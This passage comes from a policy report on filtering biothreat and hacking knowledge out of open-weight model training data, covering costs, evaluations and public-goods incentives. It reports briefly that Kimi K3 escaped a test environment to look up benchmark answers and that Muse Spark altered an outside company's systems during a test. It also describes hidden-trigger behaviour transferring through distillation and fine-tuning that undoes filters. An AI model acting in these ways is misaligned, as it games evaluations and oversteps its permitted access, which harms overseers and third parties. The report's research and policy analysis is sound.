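But the study cannot show whether OpenAI's filter worked, because it did not run the same tests on a version of gpt-oss trained without the filter. Even if the filter had removed almost nothing useful, gpt-oss might still have scored below o3 because it was less capable. A small developer can copy OpenAI's approach to testing, but this study provides no evidence that OpenAI's filter is worth copying.

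The comparison with other open models also becomes less reassuring over time. It was reassuring in August 2025 because gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. Open-weight models have since become much stronger, so a developer who uses the same standard today can release a far more capable model and still conclude that it adds little. If the standard allows each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one without any developer failing the standard. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because it uses a fixed level of capability.

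### Moonshot's filter left most of the hacking ability

Moonshot's October 2026 announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative about filtering, although it concerns hacking and not biology. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company tried to keep the model's general coding skills while removing cyber-related data from its training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

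The company compared the model with a similar version that did not have these cuts, using an in-house test in which models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open models on the same test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as announced | 81.0% |
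| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Someone who upgraded from Kimi K3 to the filtered model would still get a much better hacking assistant.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, which is a narrower goal than making the model safe. By its own figures it succeeded, because the filtered model scored below DeepSeek's and the unfiltered one would have scored above it. OpenAI applied the same kind of relative standard to gpt-oss. Such a standard becomes easier to meet whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

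The effect may be modest because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and write code to test it can do much of what hacking requires without having read about attacks. Biothreat proxy knowledge depends more on specific facts, so Moonshot's result is weak evidence about how well a biology filter would work on a model of this size.

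Moonshot may instead have applied the filter too late. Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as an upgrade of Kimi K3 with much more training. If Moonshot filtered only the data for that additional training, the model could have kept what it had already learned about hacking from K3's original data. A small developer who continues training another organisation's base model would have the same problem. Outsiders would need to know how much data Moonshot removed, and from which stages of training, to find out which explanation is right.

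Moonshot also had reasons for choosing cybersecurity. Kimi K3 drew criticism in August, when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. AsiaOne notes that China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the announcement. Neither report mentions a comparable filter for biology or a test of how well the cuts survive fine-tuning.

### Inkling and Beam

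Thinking Machines, an American AI company, took a more cautious view of filtering when it released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safe open-weight models as public goods, but treats reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation as a research question, not an established solution. The company based its release decision on tests of the finished models.

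Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, whether the models could use it, and more general misuse. One set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and with text, images and audio. In each area, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, Scale AI covered general misuse, Handshake AI covered harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research covered loss of control.

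Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines fine-tuned its models to estimate the worst that someone could do with them. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company recognised that a model can add risk without being more capable than others, for instance because it is easier to customise or can work with images. This is a useful addition to OpenAI's approach, since a novice may get more help from a convenient model than from a slightly stronger one that is hard to run.

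Few small developers could arrange testing on this scale, but some of it could be shared. Reflection AI, a start-up, released its 500-billion-parameter model Beam in October 2026 with tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safety guardrails. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the tools and the training recipes but does not mention data filtering. A company that adapts Beam to its own documents could use the tools to check whether it has accidentally weakened the model's refusals, but they don't make those refusals harder to remove on purpose.

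### How the disclosures compare

| Release | What the developer removed | How, and how much | Measured effect of filtering | Fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter | Biothreat proxy text | Keyword list; 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents | Cloze score fell from 36.3% to 24.4% | 305 million tokens restored part of the knowledge |
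| gpt-oss | Harmful content, without precise details | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Worst-case version scored below o3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber-related text and training tasks | Not reported | Exploit score fell from 90.5% to 81.0% | None reported |
| Inkling | None reported; data curation described as a research question | Not reported | Not reported | Company found no material added risk |
| Beam | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | Tools for users to run their own |

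Moonshot measured what its filter did but reported no attempt to undo it. OpenAI and Thinking Machines attacked their own models but did not isolate the effect of any filter. O'Brien and colleagues did both, but on models much less capable than the companies'. So nobody has yet published evidence on how well a biology filter resists attempts to undo it in an open-weight model that many people would use.

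Companies' worries about competitors, copyright claims and collectors apply to only some details. A company could state what percentage of its documents it removed, how much the filter changed scores on proxy knowledge and on ordinary biology, and how much fine-tuning it took to reverse the change. A collector could not learn from these figures where to find hazardous text.

The filter's effect is the most expensive of these figures to obtain, but a large company could estimate it by training two much smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The estimate might not hold for the full-size model, but it would give small developers some idea of whether the filter was worth copying.

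The lack of such figures has already made one disagreement hard to resolve. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's positive results with filtering but found them difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. The companies might have used filters of different quality or measured the damage in different subjects. OpenAI might also not have tried to replace the useful science it removed. A small developer deciding whether to filter would want to know which of these was true, because that would help show whether a better filter could avoid the damage or any filter would cause it.

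## What would it take a small developer to use the released tools?

A developer training a model about the size of EleutherAI's from scratch would probably have to spend $50,000 to $60,000, mostly on staff, to add a biology filter. That is nearly as much as the training run itself would cost. A developer that only fine-tunes cannot filter what its base model has already learned, and there seems to be no competitive base model with a documented biology filter.

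### Preparing the training data

The developer first has to decide what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio as their target and did not try to draw a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable biology. A company with hospital customers would have to draw that line and list the subjects its model must still cover. A developer also cannot copy EleutherAI's definition in full, because the paper prints the labelling instructions for Llama but redacts the criteria for risky text. The unredacted part tells Llama to count borderline documents as proxy text, and to favour that label for technical text about Covid-19. A developer that wants to keep vaccine research would need to change these instructions.

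The developer then runs the filter on every source of text, including instructions and question-and-answer data. It should record results separately for each source because the filter's accuracy varies between them. In EleutherAI's annealing data, most of the removed documents were scientific papers or web pages. Those removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, seemed to be mostly false alarms, and the classifier overruled the keyword list much more often there. A developer could reasonably use the keyword list alone for papers and add the classifier for forums.

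To choose a threshold, the developer can run the classifier once, save the scores and see how much text each threshold would remove. Experts should also read a sample of what the filter keeps, though finding no proxy text in it would not prove that the filter missed little. If they read 300 flagged documents that the classifier approved and find none, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of such documents contain any, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But at the 0.5 threshold the classifier approved about 30 million flagged documents, and 1% of those would be 300,000, twelve times the number of labelled proxy papers.

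Glarou and Jaggi take Rathi and Radford's results to mean that token filtering can tolerate labelling errors if the developer spends enough on pretraining. Small developers are the least able to spend that much.

An open-source library described in *Bergson* (2026) might help developers find what a filter missed. It estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's score on a test. The researchers fine-tuned EleutherAI's strongly filtered model on a mixture that was 85% proxy papers. Removing tokens chosen using these estimates raised the model's loss on WMDP-Bio by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens. However, finding a few stray documents among hundreds of millions is much harder than ranking text already known to be relevant.

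Finally, the developer replaces the removed text. EleutherAI did this partly with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. A developer that skips the classifier to save money has no such documents, so it must repeat some of the text it kept or find more scientific text and filter that too.

### Training and testing

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A cheap precaution is to train two small models first, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Both would probably score near chance on WMDP-Bio, so the developer should compare how well they predict the text of proxy papers that were in neither training set.

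After the full run, the developer uses the two rebuilt versions of WMDP-Bio to test for lost knowledge. The robust version has 868 questions, so a score near 35% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which makes a fall of 8 points clear while a fall of 2 could be chance.

Testing whether a model has retained its biology knowledge is harder. The two MMLU subjects that O'Brien and colleagues used have about 450 questions in total, so the margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points and a smaller loss could go unnoticed. A company with hospital customers should write its own questions on the subjects it decided to keep.

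SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 144 harmless biology prompts, some close to risky topics, that a model should always answer. SecureBio has used its tests on 52 open and closed models. The tests are useful once the developer has trained its model to refuse requests, but they measure refusals rather than knowledge, so a filtered model that answered every harmless prompt incorrectly could still do well.

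For the last test, the developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on harmless text and another on proxy papers, then repeats the knowledge tests with and without relevant documents in the prompt. It should also ask outsiders to try to recover the filtered-out knowledge, since Rosati and colleagues did this with EleutherAI's models much faster than EleutherAI had.

### What the procedure costs

O'Brien and colleagues report that building and running their most expensive filter took 0.83% as many operations as training the model. They also report that the filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 processors. Measured in processor-hours, filtering looks much more expensive:

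filtering: 1.5 × 24 × 80 = 2,880 processor-hours

training: (3.14 × 10²²) ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 15,600 processor-hours

filtering ÷ training ≈ 18%

Both percentages can be right because the processors did far fewer operations per hour in filtering than in training. At their training speed, they could have done all the filtering operations in about 130 hours.

The paper's appendices suggest some reasons. The operation count leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). If the H100s stood idle during the search, their idle hours would count towards the 2,880 but add no operations. The team also trained the classifier with 32-bit numbers and may have run it that way too. H100s process these more slowly than the 16-bit numbers used for the main model. Small classifiers also often leave a large processor partly idle. O'Brien and colleagues do not break down the 1.5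 days, so it is unclear which of these mattered most.

A developer could probably avoid much of this cost by finishing the keyword search on cheap CPUs before renting any H100s, because over 90% of the documents would need no further check. The strong filter uses only the keyword list, so it needs no H100s once someone has built the list.

The processor time needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, but training time also depends on the size of the model, so filtering adds proportionally more work for smaller models. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, filtering would take about 2,900 processor-hours and training only about 2,300. For a 70-billion-parameter model, filtering would take less than 2% as many hours as training.

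The budget below assumes an H100 costs $4 an hour. Each extra dollar an hour would add $2,880 to the cost of running the filter and about $15,600 to the cost of training. The staff costs are rough guesses, based on $15,000 a month for an engineer and $100 an hour for a biologist who spends five minutes on each document.

| Item | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the filtered model | 15,600 | $62,500 |
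| Running the filter | 2,880 | $11,500 |
| Building the keyword list and classifier | 90 to 900 | $400 to $3,700 |
| Two 1-billion-parameter test models, 50 billion tokens each | 410 | $1,700 |
| Fine-tuning tests | 34 to 136 | $140 to $540 |
| One engineer for two months | – | $30,000 |
| Expert review of 1,000 documents | – | $8,300 |

Everything except the training run costs between $52,000 and $56,000. A full-size unfiltered model for comparison would add $62,500. A developer that needed a new set of labelled papers could spend far more.

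EleutherAI's spending suggests budgeting more than the estimated processor cost. Its contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. The released models required four main training runs and eight annealing runs, which took about 68,000 processor-hours. At $4 an hour, that would cost about $273,000. The difference may reflect a higher hourly price, test runs or idle time.

### Languages, code, papers and images

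EleutherAI built its filter for English text, but many developers use a wider range of data. NVIDIA describes the training data of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 as web documents, code, images and audio, in more than 140 languages.

A developer working in Swahili could translate the labelled papers and train a new classifier on them. It could also filter without labelled papers by giving a multilingual model a written definition of the unwanted text, as Anthropic did in one of its filtering methods. In either case, someone who reads Swahili should check the results. A filter that works in only one language may not be enough, because a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another.

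Keyword filters can also make mistakes on code and scientific PDFs. They may unnecessarily remove the code for a biology program because it contains many technical terms, even if it explains none of them. Software that extracts text from PDFs can split a term across two lines, which an exact keyword search would miss, so the developer should clean up extracted text before filtering it.

A text filter cannot process a photographed page or a labelled diagram. The developer can extract the words from images and filter that text along with the captions, but some diagrams convey information without words. O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models, so their results do not show how much a model could learn from images.

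### Can removed knowledge return through another model?

Developers often train on synthetic text, which another model has written. If that text explains virology, the filter can check it like any other document. It is less clear whether knowledge can also pass through text on unrelated subjects.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with small Qwen and Gemma models. They fine-tuned teacher models on science questions, then trained students on the teachers' outputs. In one experiment, the outputs were only number sequences, yet the students gained an average of 3.2 percentage points on GPQA, a difficult science test whose questions the teachers had seen.

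This is weak evidence that facts passed through the numbers. For one student, the researchers ran a control with a teacher that had not trained on the questions, and the student still gained 2 points. The original teacher's advantage over the control was 1.5 points, or three questions on a 198-question test. On ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, the same student scored 56.3% with the trained teacher and 47.4% with the control. But that teacher had trained on different questions from those on the test, so the student may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning the facts.

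Transfer through the teachers' answers to general prompts was somewhat stronger, with a 5-point advantage for the trained teacher on GPQA. None of these experiments tested biothreat proxy knowledge, and gains of this size would not undo a filter. The main risk is still text that openly discusses the subject.

A student that learns to match its teacher's probabilities for each token, as in some forms of distillation, can pick up much more than one trained only on the teacher's text. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse requests whenever a hidden trigger appeared. With the most effective trigger, students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of requests, while one student that matched the teacher's probabilities refused 85.5%. A developer with a filtered model should therefore be more cautious about this kind of distillation, though the experiment tested the transfer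 of a behaviour, not of knowledge.

Some training methods generate new text during training, after the developer has run the filter. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns from how a teacher model would have continued it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained teachers to favour particular animals and screened the students' text for related words at every training step. A separate check still found the animal in 0.29% of the text, compared with 0.09% when the teacher had no preference. If a biology filter missed unwanted text amounting to 0.3% of 50 billion synthetic tokens, the model would train on 150 million tokens of it, about as much text as in the whole WMDP-Bio collection of proxy papers.

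Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The developer can filter the task descriptions, leave out biology tasks and restrict web searches during training, but this may not remove unwanted behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) removed the harmful actions from synthetic records of AI agents at work and found that models trained on the cleaned records were as misaligned as models trained on the originals. This is only indirect evidence about biology, since filtering generally works better on facts than on behaviour.

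Companies already make open-weight models by distillation. Meta trained its open-weight model Muse Glimmer on the outputs of its closed model Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities were likely "high risk" before Meta applied safeguards. This does not show that Muse Glimmer acquired those capabilities, but a developer that filtered only its web text would have no grounds for ruling out that its own distilled model had picked up such capabilities from its teacher model.

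### The missing filtered base model

A developer that only fine-tunes needs a base model that is good enough for its product and has a biology filter that outsiders can assess. None of the likely candidates clearly offers both.

EleutherAI's models are the best documented, but they are not competitive. On the full WMDP-Bio test, even the unfiltered model scored below all six popular open models that O'Brien and colleagues compared it with, including a Google model with only 4 billion parameters.

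Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* is a more practical choice. Google released both the base model and an instruction-following version under a licence that allows commercial use. NVIDIA's description of the training data mentions filtering for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and "safety", but not biology. OpenAI did report filtering for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own study as finding that the filter was ineffective.

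Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents another candidate. Meta has said pretraining data filtering helped the closed Muse Spark refuse dangerous biology requests. Its announcement of the open version mentions extra safety post-training but not data filtering. If Meta did filter the data, the model it judged likely "high risk" was presumably trained on filtered data, which would mean the filter left considerable capability in place.

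Muse Spark Open is also too large for many small developers. It has 816 billion parameters. Meta needed two high-end desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory to run it, and fine-tuning it would take more. The licence is less of an obstacle, since *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists a revenue limit of $20 million that applies to companies selling access to the model.

Someone could make the missing model by filtering a fully open model's training data and training again. Lambert lists Olmo 3 among the models released with their training data and code. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens would cost about $700,000 at $4 per processor-hour, and filtering at EleutherAI's speed would add about $126,000. Few companies that only fine-tune models could afford this themselves.

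### Continued pretraining and biological models

A developer that continues pretraining another organisation's model can filter the text it adds. At EleutherAI's speed, filtering 50 billion tokens would take about 260 processor-hours and cost a little over $1,000.

Filtering the added text matters most if the base model was filtered, because a developer that added a large medical collection without filtering it could accidentally restore some of the missing knowledge. EleutherAI's fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, only 0.6% of a 50-billion-token run.

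Removing sequences by their virus labels costs almost nothing, so an academic group training a protein or genome model would spend most of the extra money on an unfiltered comparison model and fine-tuning tests. The group should report both the filter's effect and the cost of recovering the removed capability, as Maiwald and colleagues did.

### What the developer can write in the model card

The developer can add to the model card after each step. It should make clear which version of the model each result describes, as the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does by stating that its results are for the default model unless it notes otherwise. These examples are for an imaginary model, with some figures borrowed from EleutherAI's:

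| Step | An honest statement |
|---|---|
| Defining the target | "We tried to remove text similar to the WMDP-Bio proxy papers. We did not assess other hazards." |
| Running the filter | "We filtered English web pages and papers. We did not filter images or text in other languages." |
| Choosing a threshold | "The filter removed 8% of documents. Experts found no proxy text in 300 flagged documents that we kept, so the true rate could be up to 1%." |
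| Replacing text | "Some replacement text came from another model, whose training data we cannot check." |
| Training | "We trained from scratch on the filtered text." |
| Testing knowledge | "The model scored 24% on the cloze test, and an unfiltered model trained the same way scored 36%." |
| Testing fine-tuning | "Fine-tuning that cost $50 restored part of the missing knowledge. We did not test larger budgets. The model can use biology that a user puts in the prompt." |

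A developer without an unfiltered model for comparison can report only its own model's score, and should add that it does not know how much of that score is due to the filter. A developer that only fine-tunes an existing model could write: "We filtered our fine-tuning data. We do not know whether the base model's developer removed biothreat-related text." It should not describe the finished model as filtered.

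## Would free safeguards lower barriers to entry, and would they lower the risk?

Free safeguards would make it cheaper for small developers to meet biosecurity expectations. The safeguards would lower the risk of biological misuse only if the developers of the strongest open-weight models used them too, because someone who wants help with a weapon can download any public model and has little reason to choose a weak one.

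### The barrier-to-entry argument

Some critics of AI safety rules fear regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, sees this danger in the growing scrutiny of open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and both sell access to closed ones.

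Biosecurity rules written for models that companies run on their own servers could favour those companies. They already screen prompts and ban accounts, so a rule requiring these measures would add little to their costs, whereas a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot comply however much it spends.

Other rules favour large companies because the cost of complying depends little on the size of the model. In the budget for adding a biology filter, the engineer and the expert review cost about $38,000. That is 61% of the $62,500 training run, but it would be 0.04% of a $100 million run. The larger company would probably spend more on staff, but not in proportion to its training costs. Regular outside testing would have a similar effect. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill on frontier models that required independent tests for catastrophic risks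 every six months. If a legislature extended such a rule to small firms, the recurring expense would be much harder for them to bear than for Anthropic.

The proposed remedy is to give small developers filters, tests and filtered models for free. In NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 organisations including Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks and to avoid premature restrictions. They don't mention biosecurity filters, but these would count as shared tools.

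The argument describes a possible future better than the present, because current laws exempt most small developers from their main safety duties. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of opposing a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Masnick expects restrictions to push developers elsewhere to build on non-American models.

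An article in Tech Policy Press argues the opposite, that open-weight models should not escape testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and the article argues that a later version should not face weaker testing just because Meta plans to publish its weights.

A rule based on what a model can do would address both concerns fairly well. It would cover dangerous open-weight models and exempt most small developers, even if no one supplied a free filter. A start-up with a strong model and few staff would still face the barrier. A free filter would help that start-up only if the regulator accepted a safeguard in the weights as an alternative to monitoring users.

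### Why good filters are scarce

If two engineers and a part-time biologist maintained a shared filter in several languages, a year's work, including 500 hours of the biologist's time, would cost $410,000 at the rates in the earlier budget. If the filter saved each developer $30,000, the savings of 14 developers a year would cover that cost, and 30 developers would save a total of $900,000. But a developer who paid for the filter alone would lose $380,000, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

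A company could instead sell the filter for $15,000 a copy, but it would struggle to find customers while no law requires small developers to filter their training data. It would also have a commercial reason to keep the filter secret, and that secrecy would stop outsiders from checking it.

These calculations concern the filter as a tool. Lower risk is another public good, and a developer that filters its training data receives only a tiny share of that benefit, but must still pay for the processors and accept a model that knows less biology. Developers therefore have only a weak reason to use a filter, even if someone else builds it and gives it away.

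Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explains why the two goods behave differently. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer added two other cases. If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the contributions of *n* people, the amount everyone enjoys is:

ordinary case: *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*

weakest link: the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*

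best shot: the largest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*

A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good. If each family builds its own stretch, the water comes in over the lowest one. The search for a cure is closer to a best-shot good, since patients need only one team to succeed.

A shared filter is a best-shot good. If one team's filter catches 98% of proxy documents and another's catches 90%, developers will use the better one, and the second team's work is largely wasted. Hirshleifer found that people under-supply best-shot goods even more than ordinary public goods, because any contribution short of the best adds nothing.

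Protection against misuse is closer to a weakest-link good, because an attacker can use whichever model is least protected. Hirshleifer's analysis gives more reason for hope here, because people free-ride less when each of them can ruin the result for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Participants contributed in turn, and free riding was lowest in the weakest-link case and highest in the best-shot case.

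The result is less encouraging for AI developers. Participants who contribute in turn can respond to what others have done, but companies that filter their data disclose too little for others to know how thorough the filtering was. Developers also disagree about whether the danger is real, and some would lose biology customers by filtering.

### An attacker who picks the strongest model

A made-up example shows how little one small developer's choice may matter. Give each public model a score from 0 to 100 for how much it would help someone misuse biology, after any tampering that person could manage. If attackers choose the most helpful model, the risk depends on:

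highest score = the largest of *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *dₙ*

where *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the scores of the *n* models that anyone can download.

Suppose two large companies have already published models that score 80 and 78 on a test of dangerous capabilities. A small developer has a model that scores 30, or 10 with a filter. The highest score among published models will be 80 whichever version the developer publishes, so the filter doesn't change the risk, though it may help the developer satisfy a customer or a funder.

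Test results from August 2025 suggest that leading models were close substitutes. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so withdrawing any one of the three would have left an attacker with nearly the same help.

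Thinking Machines and OpenAI used this reasoning when they decided that their open releases added little risk. It is sound for a single release, but a whole group of developers can use it to excuse the risk they create together. In the example, the company whose model scores 80 can correctly say that the highest score would fall only to 78 without its model, and the other company can correctly say that its own model makes no difference. Yet the two models together account for nearly all the risk.

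A small developer's choice matters more in some other cases:

| Case | Best other public model | Small developer's model: unfiltered, filtered | Highest score if it publishes the unfiltered model | Highest score if it publishes the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small language model | 80 | 30, 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Small developer takes the lead | 80 | 90, 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Specialised biological model, scored on one task | 20 | 50, 45 | 50 | 45 |
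| Strong small model; large companies publish new unfiltered models | 95 | 85, 65 | 95 | 95 |
| Strong small model; large companies filter their new models | 80 | 85, 65 | 85 | 80 |

A small developer can take the lead by finding a better training method or by distilling a strong closed model. Filtering then prevents an increase in risk, but lowering the score from 80 to 70 provides no further benefit while the older model is available.

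A change in what competitors publish could also put a small developer in the lead. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of some models but not access through an online interface. The proposal targets top-ranked foundation models, according to the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). If the final rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, the strongest new open-weight model might come from a much smaller developer elsewhere.

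Biological models are the most realistic case, because a few researchers can build one that does a particular task better than any general model. Wei and colleagues consider attackers who use such models to generate viral sequences, improve particular traits or rank candidates. Filtering is also weakest for these models. An attacker can restore a filtered protein model's performance for under $100, so the filter's reduction in the example is only 5 points. An academic group with an unusually capable biological model would do more for safety by restricting access to the weights than by filtering the data.

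The last two rows of the table show why the large companies matter most. If they filter their new models, the highest score stays at 80 instead of rising to 95. It doesn't fall below 80 because nobody can recall the old models. Once the large companies filter, the small developer's model, which made no difference before, becomes the weakest link.

The example assumes that attackers can find and run the most helpful model, which is too simple. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs expensive hardware, so someone with only a laptop might choose a small developer's model. Some attackers may also combine a biological model with a language model that helps them operate it, so the risk could exceed that of either model alone.

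### Getting every leading developer to filter

A free filter could lower the risk by persuading a reluctant large developer to filter. Suppose ten companies publish leading open-weight models, and any one of them can undo the others' work by not filtering. It costs each company $1 million to build and run its own filter, or $400,000 to run the free shared one. If all ten filter, nine gain $2 million each, perhaps by avoiding a scandal that would lead governments to restrict open weights. The tenth gains only $600,000, which is enough to cover running the shared filter but not building and running its own.

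Without a shared filter, the tenth company would have to spend $1 million on filtering to gain $600,000, so it would refuse. The other nine would then gain nothing from filtering and have no reason to do it. With the shared filter, the tenth company would spend $400,000 to gain $600,000, and all ten could profit from filtering.

Each company still has to believe that the others will filter, since it would otherwise lose its $400,000. Published results would help, and so would a hosting platform that asked every leading developer for them. Even then, some companies might not join, such as one that sells its model to virologists and could lose more from filtering than it gains. The companies also cannot prevent a stranger from fine-tuning one of their models and sharing the result, so the model with the weakest safeguards may not come from a company.

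In a weakest-link problem, it makes sense to give the filter to foreign competitors too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest, because the models spread across borders. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, compares sharing new safeguards with China to sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia, as the United States did. If Chinese companies publish the strongest weights, an American government that wants to lower the risk has more reason to help them filter than to help a small American firm do the same.

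### Which open models are public goods?

Thinking Machines calls safe open-weight models public goods because they let many people develop AI and inspect the choices that went into a model. Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, uses the same term for open models without dangerous capabilities. The qualification is important because a dangerous open model is a public harm for the same reasons that a useful one is a public good: any number of people can use it, and nobody can exclude the few who want to hurt others.

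Thinking Machines proposes to find out which kind a model is by releasing it in stages. Selected users first get access through the company's servers, then the public does, and the company publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, a company can let users fine-tune the model on its servers, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service, while it monitors them and keeps the power to revoke access. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, and a model that seems too risky today may become safe enough to publish later.

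Staged release makes sense for a company that already serves its models. A university group would have to pay for servers, monitoring and identity checks, costs that publishing weights usually avoids. A public platform that hosted models for small developers during the early stages might help them more than another free filter would.

### Proposals to pay for open models

Hedlin argues that developers who give their weights away struggle to raise capital, and proposes that the US government make an advance market commitment of tens of billions of dollars. The government would promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open-weight model meets set standards for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and would take no share in the company.

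This approach suits a best-shot good because the government pays for a working result without having to guess which team will produce it. But a firm that gets paid only at the end must first find the money to train a leading model, so the scheme would do little to help small developers directly. Small developers could benefit if the standards required each winner to publish its filter and the results of independent fine-tuning tests.

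A much smaller commitment could pay for the filtered base model that small developers lack. By the earlier estimates, a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $826,000, less than 0.01% of a $10 billion fund. A model of that size would help only developers with modest needs, but it would be a cheap way to find out whether they want a filtered model.

Hedlin also wants government agencies to prefer secure, high-performing American open-weight models when they need to run or customise a model themselves. This could help small suppliers if the agencies asked only for test results that a small firm could afford to produce. A third suggestion is that closed-model companies sell distillation rights, which would let open-weight developers train on their models' outputs. This training might also pass dangerous knowledge to the buyers' models, so sellers should exclude hazardous biology from the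 outputs.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering the large companies legal protection instead of money. These companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

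This might be the most useful of the proposals for a firm that only fine-tunes, because it would supply strong base models that someone else had paid to test. It would do less for a small developer that pretrains its own models, because that developer would have to compete with free models from much richer companies. Its effect on biological risk depends on the evaluation. If the evaluators tested only the model as released, they would miss what someone could do with fine-tuning and a search tool, and each scheduled release could raise the highest score in the example.

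Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would instead require large companies to publish small "analog" models, scaled-down versions of their best models that are trained similarly and distilled from them. Outsiders could use these for safety research without getting the full model. Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered analog from the same company could also provide some of the missing evidence on how well its biology filter works.

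Some people object to any state involvement. The policy analyst Dean Ball has warned that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published by Truth on the Market, replies that this misunderstands how markets create value. Either way, paying for a shared filter would be closer to publishing weather data than to running an AI company.

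### Would a ban make shared safeguards pointless?

Hedlin reports that some AI safety experts expect governments to ban open-weight models "before too long", but thinks a ban would be a big mistake. The best argument for a ban is that published weights can't be recalled and no known safeguard withstands someone who has them. This problem is more serious in biology. Amodei, who opposes a blanket ban, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help attackers quickly, while a defence would take years at best to develop and distribute.

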